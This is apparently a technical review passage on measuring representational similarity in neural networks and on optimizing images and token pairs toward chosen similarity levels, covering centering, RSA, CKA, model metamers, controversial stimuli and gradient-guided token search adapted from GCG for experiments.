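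Centering can also remove useful information. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's hidden states for 169 demographic groups with survey data. Centering raised the correlation with the surveys from 0.19 to 0.30 over all pairs of groups, but lowered it among groups of the same type, for all three types tested. Studies should therefore report whether they centered and which inputs they averaged over.

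### What a similarity of 0.6 means

The meaning of a target similarity such as 0.6 depends on the token position and the method of centering, as well as on the model and layer. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an extreme case in Mamba, a language model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. For ten unrelated sentences, the final states had an average cosine of 0.9999, with a standard deviation of 0.000044. Averaging the same model's outputs over all tokens gave an average cosine of 0.453, with a standard deviation of 0.328. A cosine of 0.6 is unremarkable for the averaged outputs, but it is about 9,000 standard deviations below the average for the final states, so searching ordinary sentences for such a pair would almost certainly fail.

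The same issue affects comparisons between models. Kolling and colleagues used uncentered cosines from each model's last layer, where even two copies of the same token can have different hidden states. Pairs in their interval of 0.60 to 0.65 may be typical in one model and rare in another.

*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a single vector, on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For one encoder, pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, while for another the average was 0.19. The share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 ranged from 17.5% to 84.5% across encoders. The encoders agreed much better on the order of the pairs, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 with the human ratings. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) likewise found that two encoders ranked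 18,785 pairs of idioms similarly, but that the same threshold kept very different numbers of them.

Because cosines rank the pairs mostly correctly, Tacheny corrected their scale. For each encoder, Tacheny used other rated pairs to fit an increasing function that converts cosines into human ratings. Among pairs that scored at least 0.8, the share that people also rated that highly was 29% to 73% before the correction, depending on the encoder, and 79% to 86% after it.

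Human ratings are rarely available for arbitrary token pairs, but researchers can compare pairs by *percentile* without them. The researcher draws several thousand random pairs from the pool of possible stimuli and measures their similarity at the layer and position the experiment will use. A candidate pair's percentile is the percentage of these random pairs that are less similar. Pairs chosen at the 90th percentile in every model are equally unusual, even if their cosines are 0.5 in one model and 0.99 in another, but their representations may still overlap by different amounts. The percentile also depends on the pool, since a pair that is unusually similar among pairs of random tokens may be ordinary among pairs of animal names.

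### Comparing sets of inputs

Many questions concern more than two inputs. For n inputs, researchers compute a *dissimilarity matrix* with one entry for each pair, typically

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − r(hᵢ, hⱼ)

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which neuroscientists introduced in 2008, compares two such matrices for the same inputs. They can come from two models, two layers, or a model and a brain. The hidden states may have different sizes, because both matrices have one row and one column per input. The score is

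RSA(A, B) = ρₛ(Dᴬ, Dᴮ)

where ρₛ is the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, taken over the n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs. If three pairs have dissimilarities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 in one model and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 in the other, the order is the same and RSA is 1.

RSA therefore ignores the size of the differences. With cosines in place of r, it also ignores rotation, so it cannot show which coordinates hold the information. It can also miss differences in how two models represent similar inputs. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) simulated 20 points in five clusters. RSA was still 0.93 when they shuffled the points within each cluster and kept the cluster centers, but 0.14 when they moved the centers and kept the arrangement within clusters.

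*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced an alternative, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). Let X and Y hold the hidden states from the two sources, with one row per input, after subtracting the average row from each. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the cosine between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the tables of inner products between inputs, with each table treated as one long vector. CKA ignores rotation, overall scale and any constant component. Unlike RSA, it uses the sizes of the inner products, so the directions in which hidden states vary most have the greatest influence. Those can be very few. In most of the models that Holmström and colleagues tested from the BLOOM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families, two directions were enough to cover 98% of the variance at the layer they examined.

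CKA between unrelated representations is also well above zero when there are few inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this expected score rises with the number of coordinates d relative to the number of inputs n. For representations made of independent random numbers with equal variance, it is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 coordinates, that is 0.5 for 1,000 inputs and 0.95 for 50. Real hidden states vary mostly in fewer than d directions, which lowers the expected score, but it can still be high for the small stimulus sets typical of controlled experiments.

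One correction is to shuffle which row of Y goes with which row of X, recompute the score many times, and count only the part of the original score that exceeds nearly all of the shuffled scores. Earlier studies had reported that vision and language models come to represent the world more similarly as they grow. After this correction, most of that trend disappeared for measures such as CKA, although an input's nearest neighbors were still similar across models.

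The chance level may also explain a puzzling result from Holmström and colleagues, who used CKA to compare each model's representations of 1,012 sentences across ten languages. The scores for all 21 models fell between 0.58 and 0.73 and had almost no relation to how well skills learned in English carried over to other languages (a rank correlation of 0.14). A measure based on nearest neighbors had a rank correlation of 0.90. Holmström and colleagues attribute CKA's narrow range to anisotropy, but their formula subtracts the average, which removes any component common to all the representations. With up to 5,120 coordinates and only 1,012 sentences, a high chance level is at least as plausible an explanation.

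Token position also matters when comparing sets of inputs. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) compared Qwen3-14B's hidden states for image captions with a vision model's representations of the images, using a version of CKA that corrects for chance. The score was 0.18 when they averaged the hidden states over the prompt tokens and 0.41 when they averaged them over the tokens Qwen generated in response.

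### Sentence groups that share one property

Two models might score well on RSA only because both separate sentences about cooking from sentences about football. To test whether models also agree on finer distinctions, Wu and Khosla built five classes of sentence groups. Each class has 150 *anchor* sentences, and each anchor has 50 neighbors that share one property with it. One language model wrote the sentences, another checked them, and automatic rules caught repetitive wording. For example, in the class that holds syntax fixed, a neighbor could not reuse any of its anchor's content words. That class was the hardest to build and accounted for over 16,000 of the nearly 30,000 sentences they recorded as discarded.

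They then compared 16 models, from BERT to Mistral-7B, using centered hidden states from the second-to-last layer, averaged over tokens. RSA between two models averaged 0.48 across the anchors. The table shows the average within groups.

| What the neighbors share | What varies | RSA within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Task or correct response | Phrasing | 0.52 |
| Meaning | Words and syntax | 0.50 |
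| Discourse context | The sentence within that context | 0.46 |
| Relations between entities | Which entities | 0.44 |
| Syntactic form | Content words and meaning | 0.33 |

RSA was slightly higher among 50 sentences with the same meaning than across the anchors, which suggests that the models agree on more than broad topics. Agreement was clearly weaker only among sentences with the same syntax, which also scored lowest on two other measures. These scores don't show what the models agree on. Within a group of paraphrases, it could be word choice, sentence structure, length, or unintended patterns in sentences written by a language model.

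Selecting sentences by their distance inside the models gave a very different result. Among 10,000 web sentences, agreement was about 0.53 over all pairs but only about 0.10 over pairs in which one sentence was among the other's 50 nearest neighbors. Part of this drop is expected, because distances between close neighbors cover a narrower range, which tends to lower a correlation.

Wu and Khosla also changed the sentences for only one of the two models. Adding or removing a negation, as in "Nobody is riding the bicycle" and "A person is riding the bicycle", reduced RSA from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping roles, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", barely affected it. The swapped sentences contain the same words, so averaging over tokens may have hidden a difference that individual hidden states would show.

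### Testing a measure on constructed vectors

The flaw in the uncentered cosine of (10, 1) and (10, −1) was easy to see because the vectors' structure was known. Researchers can also test more complicated measures by constructing vectors with a known structure and checking whether each measure recovers it.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, did this for a measure of how language models represent words that belong to two classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They averaged the hidden states of each word i in each class c and split the average into four parts:

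M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall average, α(i) is what word i contributes in both classes, and β(c) is what class c contributes for all words. The *interaction* γ(i, c) is what is left, such as something specific to "walk" as a verb. They measured α, β and γ by each one's share of their total squared length.

Because γ is a remainder, it includes random variation from the limited number of sentences behind each average, so a naive calculation would show an interaction even where none exists. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the sentences into two halves, estimated γ separately in each and took the dot product of the two estimates, whose random errors are independent and so cancel out on average. For language models, they also divided each coordinate by its standard deviation to keep a few large coordinates from dominating the result.

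The test applied the calculation 252,000 times to vectors built from known parts plus noise. With 24 observations per word and class and at least 768 coordinates, the median estimate was 10.1% when the true interaction share was 10%, and 50.3% when it was 50%. When there was no interaction, the measure falsely detected one in about 5% of runs, as expected for a 95% confidence interval. False detections of a class effect reached 14% in vectors with eight coordinates, but vectors from the language models studied had at least 768.

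Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages, some of which had no interaction between words and classes. In the widest networks with a nonlinear activation function, the measure still detected a small interaction in 45% of runs on those languages. The measure's false detection rate is near 5%, so an error in the measure is unlikely to explain this result, and the networks themselves probably created the interaction. In six pretrained language models, the interaction between words and parts of speech made up 10% to 24% of the total.

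## Optimizing images toward a chosen similarity

To train a vision network, engineers keep the images fixed and adjust the network's weights. To optimize a stimulus, researchers freeze the weights and adjust the pixels instead. They start from an image x, often random noise, and define a loss L(x), a number that gets smaller as the image gets closer to what they want. They then use the gradient ∇L to move all the pixels a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

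x ← x − η ∇L(x)

Here η sets the size of the step. Researchers repeat this hundreds or thousands of times.

To produce images with a chosen similarity, we need a loss that is lowest at that value rather than at an extreme. Let r be the Pearson correlation between a layer's activity for two images, and let t be the target. The loss (r − t)² has the gradient 2(r − t)∇r. The sign of r − t determines the direction of each descent step, so the step makes the images less alike when r is above t and more alike when r is below it. At the target the gradient is zero, so the pixels stop changing.

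### Image pairs for a memory experiment

The nonmonotonic plasticity hypothesis predicts that learning pushes two memories apart only if they overlap moderately, but it doesn't specify how much overlap is moderate. Past experience can also shift the point where learning switches from pushing memories apart to pulling them together. An experiment with two or three levels of similarity might therefore sample only one side of the predicted U-shaped curve, and the effect would appear to rise or fall steadily with similarity.

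Wammes and colleagues needed many evenly spaced levels of similarity to see the whole curve. They thought photographs were very unlikely to be spaced this way in a chosen layer, and the meaning of familiar objects could also have changed how people saw them. They therefore synthesized abstract images with GoogLeNet, a network trained to label objects using more than a million photographs.

The procedure used 12 of GoogLeNet's layers. In the top four, the target correlation ranged from 0 to 1 across the set. In the lower eight it was always 0.25, so that pairs at different levels wouldn't also differ in how alike their simpler features were. There were three phases:

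1. **Choosing endpoints.** Each layer has many channels, and each channel responds to one kind of feature. For each of the 128 channels in one upper layer, Wammes and colleagues optimized an image that activated it as strongly as possible. They ran these images through the network and kept the 16 channels whose images had the least correlated activity in the top four layers. These formed eight pairs of channels.
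2. **Initializing.** Each pair of channels gave rise to eight pairs of images, with targets in equal steps from 0 to 1. Both images began as noise. If the channels were 17 and 85 and the target was 0.14, the optimizer gave channel 17 full weight and channel 85 a weight of 0.14 for the first image, and did the reverse for the second. The higher the target, the more the two images had in common after these 200 steps.
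3. **Tuning the correlation.** For another 200 steps, the loss was the squared gap between the current and intended correlations in the selected layers.

This produced 64 pairs, eight at each level of similarity. Wammes and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times, enlarging the images by 40% each time, so that the correlation wouldn't depend on features of a single size. They also smoothed the images, because this kind of optimization tends to fill them with fine edges. Finally, they cropped away outer pixels that the optimizer had rarely updated. Some of those pixels had contributed to the correlation, so the final similarities are close to the targets but not exact.

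### Checks on a network, on people and in the brain

The close match in GoogLeNet's top four layers shows that the optimizer worked. As intended, similarity in the lower layers did not vary with the target level. But the optimizer might have met the targets through details that only GoogLeNet responds to, so Wammes and colleagues ran the same comparison in VGG19, which has a different architecture.

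They also asked 30 people to arrange the images on a screen, with similar ones close together. The distance between the two images in a pair, averaged over participants, correlated at −0.81 with the intended level of similarity. Individual participants' correlations averaged −0.55, and all were negative. The first correlation is stronger because averaging removes much of the variation between people, so it overstates how well the intended levels predict one person's arrangement.

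During brain scans, 41 people saw eight of the pairs, one at each level, with the images in random order. Only the lateral occipital and parahippocampal cortex tracked the intended similarity, and only weakly. The images were also meant to target the inferior temporal cortex, but the correlation there was 0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the relation was slightly negative (−0.11).

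A whole-brain search found two clusters centered on the lateral occipital cortex. The clusters were no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only the 36 people who completed the learning task. In their reply to reviewers, Wammes and colleagues suggest that the smaller sample may be the reason, because the brain maps from the two analyses had a correlation of 0.93.

In the learning task, these 36 people watched six sequences in which the first image of each pair was always followed by the second. They weren't told about the pairs and only had to press a button when a small gray square appeared. Wammes and colleagues measured how similar the brain activity for the two images in each pair was before and after these sequences. They fitted a curve with the predicted dip to the changes in similarity for all but one participant, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this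 with each participant left out in turn.

In the dentate gyrus, the part of the hippocampus where they most expected the dip, the predicted and actual changes had an average correlation of 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.27. Pairs with targets of 0.57 and 0.71 became less alike, each by about 0.09. Pairs with a target of 1 became more alike by 0.06, but the confidence interval for that increase included zero. The experiment supports the prediction for moderate overlap but does not settle the prediction for strong overlap. The curve did not fit reliably in the other parts of the hippocampus or in the hippocampus as a whole.

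Fixing the lower layers at 0.25 may have contributed to the weak result at the top of the range. Wammes and colleagues speculate that images with more overlap at every stage of vision might have activated each other's memories strongly enough to pull them together. The study also has no behavioral evidence that participants learned the pairs. They didn't respond faster to squares on the second image of a pair, but the squares appeared at random, so there was no reason to expect faster responses.

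### Model metamers

At the highest level of similarity, the two images should match almost perfectly in the upper layers and only weakly in the lower ones. A *model metamer* is a more extreme case, an input that differs from a reference input but produces nearly the same activity at a chosen layer. The term comes from color vision, where physically different mixtures of light look identical if they affect the eye's three types of color receptor in the same way.

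The loss in the memory experiment fixes one number per layer for each pair of images, whereas a metamer has to match every number in the layer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from noise and minimized

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A is the layer's activity for a natural image and A′ is its activity for the image being optimized. Later layers receive only the matched activity, so they match too, up to the network's final answer. Earlier layers can still differ. Feather and colleagues kept an image only if its activity matched the original's much better than chance, judged against a million random pairs, and the network gave both the same label.

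Even a perfect match leaves most of the image free to vary. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, count the independent directions in which small changes to the input leave a layer's activity nearly unchanged. If the input has d numbers and the matrix of derivatives of the layer's activity with respect to the input has rank r, there are d − r such directions. Xu and colleagues study networks that process graphs, but the calculation is the same for images. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and the vision network ResNet50 reduces it to 2,048 just before the final classification, so at least 148,480 directions are free at that layer.

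Some of this freedom is useful, because a network that recognizes birds should ignore the lighting and the bird's position. Feather and colleagues wanted to know whether networks ignore the same things as people. If they do, a metamer of a bird photograph may look different from the original, but people should still see a bird.

Participants sorted natural images and metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For all ten standard vision networks, participants' recognition of the metamers fell as the matched layer got deeper, and it was close to chance at the last layers. Many of these metamers looked like noise, yet the networks classified them as accurately as the original photographs. Metamers of spoken words from two speech networks also became unrecognizable, as did those from vision networks trained without labels.

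An unrecognizable metamer is a counterexample to the claim that a layer discards only information that people ignore. It doesn't show how often the mismatch matters for ordinary photographs. A recognizable metamer would show less, because a network that merely copied its input would also yield one.

The matches were generally very close, and how close they were did not predict whether people recognized the image. This suggests that the problem lay in the network rather than the optimizer. Penalizing rough images made the results somewhat more recognizable to people, but still far less so than photographs. At an early layer of the network AlexNet, only 2 of 400 images met the criteria under the strongest penalty. Feather and colleagues avoid such penalties in their main experiments because the penalties can hide the mismatch that the experiments are meant to reveal. Wammes and colleagues,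 by contrast, could smooth their images freely because they needed pictures that would work on people.

Changing how the network was trained helped more. In *adversarial training*, a network learns to give the right label to images with small changes chosen to fool it. Metamers from networks trained this way were much easier for people to recognize. Training with random changes of the same size brought no such benefit. Metamers from late layers were still harder to recognize than natural images.

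Feather and colleagues also tested whether other networks could recognize each network's metamers. Like people, other networks mostly failed to recognize late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet50. Across networks and layers, the metamers that other networks recognized were largely the same ones that people recognized. Much of the mismatch with people therefore comes from invariances specific to a single network. Standard scores for how well a network predicts brain activity had no significant correlation with how recognizable its metamers were to people.

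### Matching several networks at once

If images fail to transfer because of what one network alone ignores, optimizing them for several networks should help. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by taking ten steps on one network, then ten on the next, in rotation. When they used groups of convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the whole image, other networks recognized about 42% of the late-layer metamers on average, compared with under 20% in most of their earlier experiments. Groups of vision transformers, which use attention, did not produce metamers that other networks could often recognize. Transformers with adversarial training produced natural-looking images, but other networks still recognized them poorly, so an image that looks natural will not necessarily transfer.

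Lukas and colleagues describe the images from convolutional networks as more human-like, but they base this on other networks and automatic measures of image quality, and ran no experiment with people. Feather and colleagues found that recognition by other networks predicts recognition by people, but their finding was for metamers of single networks. Images optimized for several networks could be recognized by similar networks without being any clearer to people.

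In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) grouped 80 vision networks into 15 families by architecture. They fitted each network to brain scans so that it predicted a person's response to an image in V1 or in a later visual area, hV4. They then made 9,000 metamers, each of which had to preserve the predictions of every network in one family, and measured how much these images changed the predictions of all the families. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 is the average difference between two unrelated photographs.

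The average error was 0.09 in the family an image was made for and 0.41 in the others. Although all the networks had been fitted to the same brain areas, they differed in which changes to an image affected their predictions. Metamers made for the VGG family preserved other families' predictions fairly well, but metamers made for other families preserved VGG's predictions less well. The pattern was reversed for the MobileNet family.

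Some of this asymmetry may come from the design, because the families contained between 1 and 15 networks and a metamer for a larger family has to meet more constraints. Ono and colleagues did not show the images to people or measure the brain's response to them, so their results show how the fitted models relate to each other but not which model is closest to the brain.

### Controversial stimuli

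Metamers keep one network's activity constant, and researchers test later how the network compares with people. A *controversial stimulus* is an input on which two models give clearly different answers. At least one model must be wrong, so people's answers will be evidence against one or both.

*Controversial stimuli* gives a score for such images. If model A should see a 7 and model B a 3, the score is

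c = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

where p_A(7) is the probability that model A assigns to a 7 being in the image. Suppose A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, while B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.1 to a 7. The four terms are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, so the score is 0.8. If B also saw a 7, the last term would be small and so would the score. The optimizer starts from noise and raises the score, and the study used images that reached at least 0.75. Nothing in the score requires the image to look like a digit.

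The first experiment compared nine models of handwritten digit recognition. Thirty people judged how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. When both models in a pair had learned only to assign labels, the images usually looked meaningless to people, which was evidence against both. When one was a generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like, people usually recognized the same digit as that model. A generative model also predicted people's judgments best over the whole set, but it predicted each person's judgments less well than the average of the other people's judgments did.

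On ordinary digits alone, however, models trained only to assign labels predicted people's answers better than the generative models did. A second experiment, with 60 people and small color photographs, also favored a partly generative model across the whole image set, but on the controversial images alone that model was not significantly better than networks with adversarial training. The choice of images therefore affects which model seems to match people best, and a good score on ordinary images does not predict a good score on unusual ones.

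*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to text. The study compared nine language models, from simple tables of word sequences to GPT-2, using pairs of eight-word sentences. In each pair, one model assigned a higher probability to the first sentence and another model assigned a higher probability to the second. One hundred people then chose the sentence they would be more likely to encounter.

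With randomly paired sentences from Reddit, no model predicted people's choices significantly better than any other. Clear differences appeared with controversial pairs selected from the same kind of text, and larger ones with new sentences created by replacing words. On these new sentences, the weakest models agreed with people less than half the time. GPT-2 predicted people's choices best over all trials, but less well than people's choices predict one another's.

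The edited sentences also exposed errors in the stronger models. For example, the researchers changed words in "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" to make it less probable for GPT-2 but no less probable for ELECTRA, another language model. The result was "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". Overall, for every model, including GPT-2, people preferred the original sentences to edited versions that the model rated at least as probable.

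### When a similarity holds for only one network

An optimizer will use any feature that lowers the loss, even one that other networks and people don't respond to. Whether this is a problem depends on what the stimuli are for. If a hypothesis concerns the network itself, as in Kolling and colleagues' experiment with tokens, a feature that only this network uses is still part of its representation. Even then, the results may not apply to ordinary inputs. Ono and colleagues caution that images optimized from noise may show how a network behaves far outside the range of its training data.

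Stimuli meant to tell researchers something about people must also have the intended effect on people. Testing them on a second network is easy and can catch features peculiar to the first, which is why Feather and colleagues suggest it for screening images. But the test misses errors that both networks share. *Controversial stimuli* points out that one image can fool two models in the same way, and comparing their answers then doesn't reveal the error.

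*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) uses people's judgments during the optimization. A program changes a photograph along a direction defined by a network's features. A participant then tries to tell the new image from the original, and the answer determines the size of the next change. The procedure estimates how far the image can change in that direction before people notice.

Participants were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than in its late ones, which suggests that its early stages match human vision less well. Kamao and colleagues tested only three components at each of three layers, because each new image has to be ready within a few seconds and people can judge only a limited number. They directly measured what people notice, but only for a tiny part of the ways an image can change.

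## Searching for tokens with a chosen similarity

Unlike pixels, tokens can't be adjusted in small steps. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has only 32,000 possible token embeddings at each position. A vector between two of them belongs to no token, so no prompt can produce it. To bring the hidden states of two tokens to a cosine similarity of 0.5, for example, researchers have to swap whole tokens. Gradients help them choose which swaps to try first.

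### Ranking replacements with one gradient

A model normally looks up an embedding by the token's number, and this step has no gradient. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes the standard solution, which is to write the lookup as a multiplication. The *one-hot vector* of token a has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 at position a and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the embedding table E gives row a of E, the same embedding that the lookup returns. This product has a gradient with respect to every entry of the one-hot vector, including the zeros.

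Let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to this one-hot vector. Replacing token a with token b changes entry a from 1 to 0 and entry b from 0 to 1, so the first-order estimate of the effect is

L(b) − L(a) ≈ g_b − g_a

Because g_a is the same for every candidate, researchers can rank the candidates by g_b alone, with the most negative value first. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients, is enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap, whereas finding the exact effects would require a separate run of the model for each.

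The estimate assumes that the slope of the loss stays the same between the current embedding and the new one. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that language models handle abnormally, stresses that such estimates are most accurate close to the starting point. A replacement token's embedding may be far from the current one, so researchers use the ranking only to shortlist tokens for testing.

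*HotFlip* (2017) introduced swaps based on the gradient of one-hot vectors, and AutoPrompt (2020) improved on it by considering several candidates for each swap. According to *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), small changes to AutoPrompt then led to Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for adversarial prompts.

### The search for a token pair

Kolling and colleagues adapted GCG to find pairs of tokens whose last-layer hidden states have a cosine within a given interval. Each prompt consists of a marker for the start of the text followed by the two tokens, with nothing between them. The search works as follows:

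1. Draw a token x at random, leaving out stop words (such as "the"), punctuation and numerals. Start with the pair (x, x).
2. Run the model and compute the cosine r between the hidden states at the two positions. If r is in the target interval, stop.
3. Keep the first token fixed. Compute the gradient of the loss (r − t)², where t is the midpoint of the interval, with respect to the one-hot vector of the second token.
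4. Take the 256 tokens with the most negative gradients, run the model with each of them in second place, and keep the one with the smallest actual loss.
5. Go back to step 2, up to 100 times. If the cosine still isn't in the interval, start again with a new x.

Suppose the interval is 0.50 to 0.55, so that t is 0.525, and the current pair has a cosine of 0.90. Its loss is (0.90 − 0.525)² ≈ 0.141. To keep the example short, the shortlist has three tokens instead of 256.

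| Rank by gradient | Actual cosine | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.031 |

The top-ranked token overshoots the midpoint, leaving the cosine as far below it as the old one was above, so the swap would bring the cosine no closer. The search selects the second token instead, but the resulting cosine of 0.47 is still outside the interval, so the search continues. Because the cosine is now too low, the gradient changes sign, and the next shortlist contains tokens that should raise it.

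This ranking naturally leads to overshooting. The gradient of the loss is 2(r − t) times the gradient of the cosine, so at 0.90 the top-ranked tokens are those with the largest estimated drop in cosine, whether or not that drop would end near 0.525. The search could instead use the same kind of gradient to estimate the cosine for each token, then shortlist the tokens whose estimates are closest to the target.

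The loss formula in Kolling and colleagues' appendix probably contains a misprint. According to the text, the loss targets the midpoint of the interval, but the formula has a minus sign where the midpoint needs a plus, which gives half the interval's width. That is 0.025 for all 17 intervals, so the printed formula would push every search toward the same cosine near zero. The appendix also describes the winning candidate as the one closest to the target range, which fits the midpoint. An earlier abstract, Kolling and Toneva (2025), *Non-Monotonic Plasticity in Large Language Models*, gives no formula but also describes a search that adjusts the second token until the similarity falls within the target range.

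Starting from (x, x) also affects which pairs the search returns. The second copy of x has the first as context, so the cosine between them can be well below 1. In Mistral-7B, for example, the pair (One, One) has a cosine between 0.45 and 0.50. If the cosine is already in the target interval, the search returns (x, x) unchanged. Kolling and colleagues print 18 example pairs for the interval from 0.90 to 0.95, three for each model, and 16 of them are a token followed by itself. A study that needs two different tokens has to exclude such pairs explicitly.

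### When the gradient is a poor guide

When Kolling and colleagues applied the search to earlier layers of three models, choosing the tokens with the most negative gradients no longer consistently lowered the loss. They compared this to gradient descent with steps that are too large, and adopted *backtracking*, a remedy from numerical optimization.

The revised search considers only tokens whose gradient lies between −B and 0 for some bound B, which excludes the tokens with the largest estimated effects. It also applies the *Armijo condition*, which requires the actual drop in the loss to be at least a set fraction of the estimated drop. Kolling and colleagues used a fraction of 0.3, so a swap with an estimated drop of 0.10 must reduce the loss by at least 0.03. If a swap falls short, the search rejects it and multiplies B by 0.2, which limits the next shortlist to tokens with smaller estimated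 effects. The search stores the best pair found so far. If it hasn't converged after 100 iterations, the best pair is placed in whichever interval it fits, unless that interval is already full.

With these changes, Kolling and colleagues filled every interval up to 0.80 in early, middle and late layers. They had less success above that. The interval from 0.90 to 0.95 had only 7% to 29% as many stimuli as a full interval, depending on the layers and the phase of the experiment.

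Bounding the gradient does not guarantee an accurate estimate. The entry g_b is the dot product of token b's embedding and the gradient at the current embedding. If these two vectors are nearly at right angles, g_b is small even when b is far from the current embedding and the estimate is poor. *GlitchMiner* restricts distance more directly by limiting the candidates to a small, local part of the token space.

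Cardoso and colleagues measured the quality of the ranking in a related task, searching for prompts of about ten tokens that strongly activate a chosen direction in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. For 50 such directions, they retraced earlier searches and tried new swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradients. Tokens near the top of this list were hardly more likely to improve the prompt than those near the bottom, but the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. When they drew tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, better-ranked tokens improved the prompt more often. The gradient ranking also placed some tokens that lowered the loss too low, mostly punctuation and formatting. The ranking is therefore useful for narrowing the vocabulary, but too noisy to replace testing a few hundred candidates.

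The outcome also varied between runs. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated a search from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically spanned 0.20 on a scale where 1 is the strongest activation in a large text collection. A search over several tokens can get stuck in a *local minimum*, where no single swap helps even though changing two tokens together would. This can't happen with only one free token, because one swap can reach every possible pair. If a search for a token pair gets stuck, either no suitable partner exists for that x or the shortlist keeps leaving it out.

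Relative to the other methods, GCG did best in the first layers of Gemma 2 2B and worse in later ones. Kolling and colleagues, by contrast, had more trouble in earlier layers. The two studies used different models and prompt lengths, and one maximized an activation while the other aimed for a set value. Neither result shows that gradients are generally more reliable in early or in late layers.

### Scanning the vocabulary instead

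With 256 candidates per iteration and up to 100 iterations, the search may evaluate 25,600 pairs for a single x. Kolling and colleagues put the usable vocabulary of Llama 2 at about 28,000 tokens, so a search that runs all 100 iterations evaluates about as many pairs as testing every possible partner would. For Llama-3.2-1B, which has about 10,000 usable tokens, it evaluates about two and a half times as many pairs as a complete scan.

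A scan also gives much more information. It yields the exact cosine between x and every partner, so it finds all the suitable partners for all 17 intervals. Each run of the model also produces the hidden states at every layer, while a search has to start over for each interval and layer. If a researcher wants one partner for x in every interval, a scan of Llama 2 is cheaper than 17 searches as soon as the searches average more than about six iterations:

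28,000 / (17 × 256) ≈ 6.4

Kolling and colleagues needed 12 pairs in each interval, or 204 per model. Twelve scans of Llama 2, totaling 336,000 very short runs, could provide all of them if each x has a partner in every interval. The same 12 first tokens would then appear at every level of similarity, so differences between first tokens could not explain a difference between levels.

For a single free token, gradients therefore help mainly when the search converges within a few iterations. They are much more useful for longer sequences. Two free tokens allow 28,000² = 784 million combinations and three allow about 22 trillion, which is too many to scan, but a gradient-guided search still tests only a few hundred candidates in each iteration.

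### Sampling, relaxing and searching without gradients

Another option is to draw random pairs, measure them and sort them into bins. Kolling and colleagues did this with their million pairs when they also needed to control a second property. Most of the pairs had low to middling similarity, and a few bins still had too few. If a fraction p of all pairs falls into an interval, finding 12 of them takes 12/p draws on average, which is 1,200 draws if one pair in a hundred qualifies and 1.2 million if one in 100,000 does.

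The advantage of sampling is that the pairs in a bin are a random sample of all pairs that belong there. A gradient-guided search returns only the pairs its shortlists lead to, and it may return the same tokens repeatedly. Of the 51 example pairs that Kolling and colleagues print for Llama 2, three have "Autres" as their second token, which would be very unlikely if the second tokens were drawn at random from 28,000.

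Ben-Tov and Sharif, who built a toolkit for optimizing text, describe two other families of methods. *Continuous relaxation* treats the embedding as an ordinary vector, optimizes it by gradient descent, and converts it to a token during the search or at the end. Unlike a token, the vector can be changed in small steps, but the conversion can undo the result. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, note that replacing an optimized embedding with the nearest token can leave the target feature only weakly active. The same problem would arise with similarity. An optimized vector may reach a cosine of exactly 0.525 while its nearest token has a cosine of 0.8.

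The remaining family of methods uses the loss but not its gradients. One example is *beam search*, which keeps a set of promising prompts, extends each with tokens that are likely under the model, and retains the best results. Cardoso and colleagues compared a beam search with GCG on 486 directions in Gemma 2 2B. GCG reached the higher activation for 56% of them, but the beam search was slightly ahead in the last layers. Their own method starts with a beam search and then alternates at random between swaps guided by gradients and swaps guided by the model's predictions. It beat GCG on 70% of the directions and the beam search on 84%, so GCG and beam search seem to find different prompts.

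### Keeping longer text fluent

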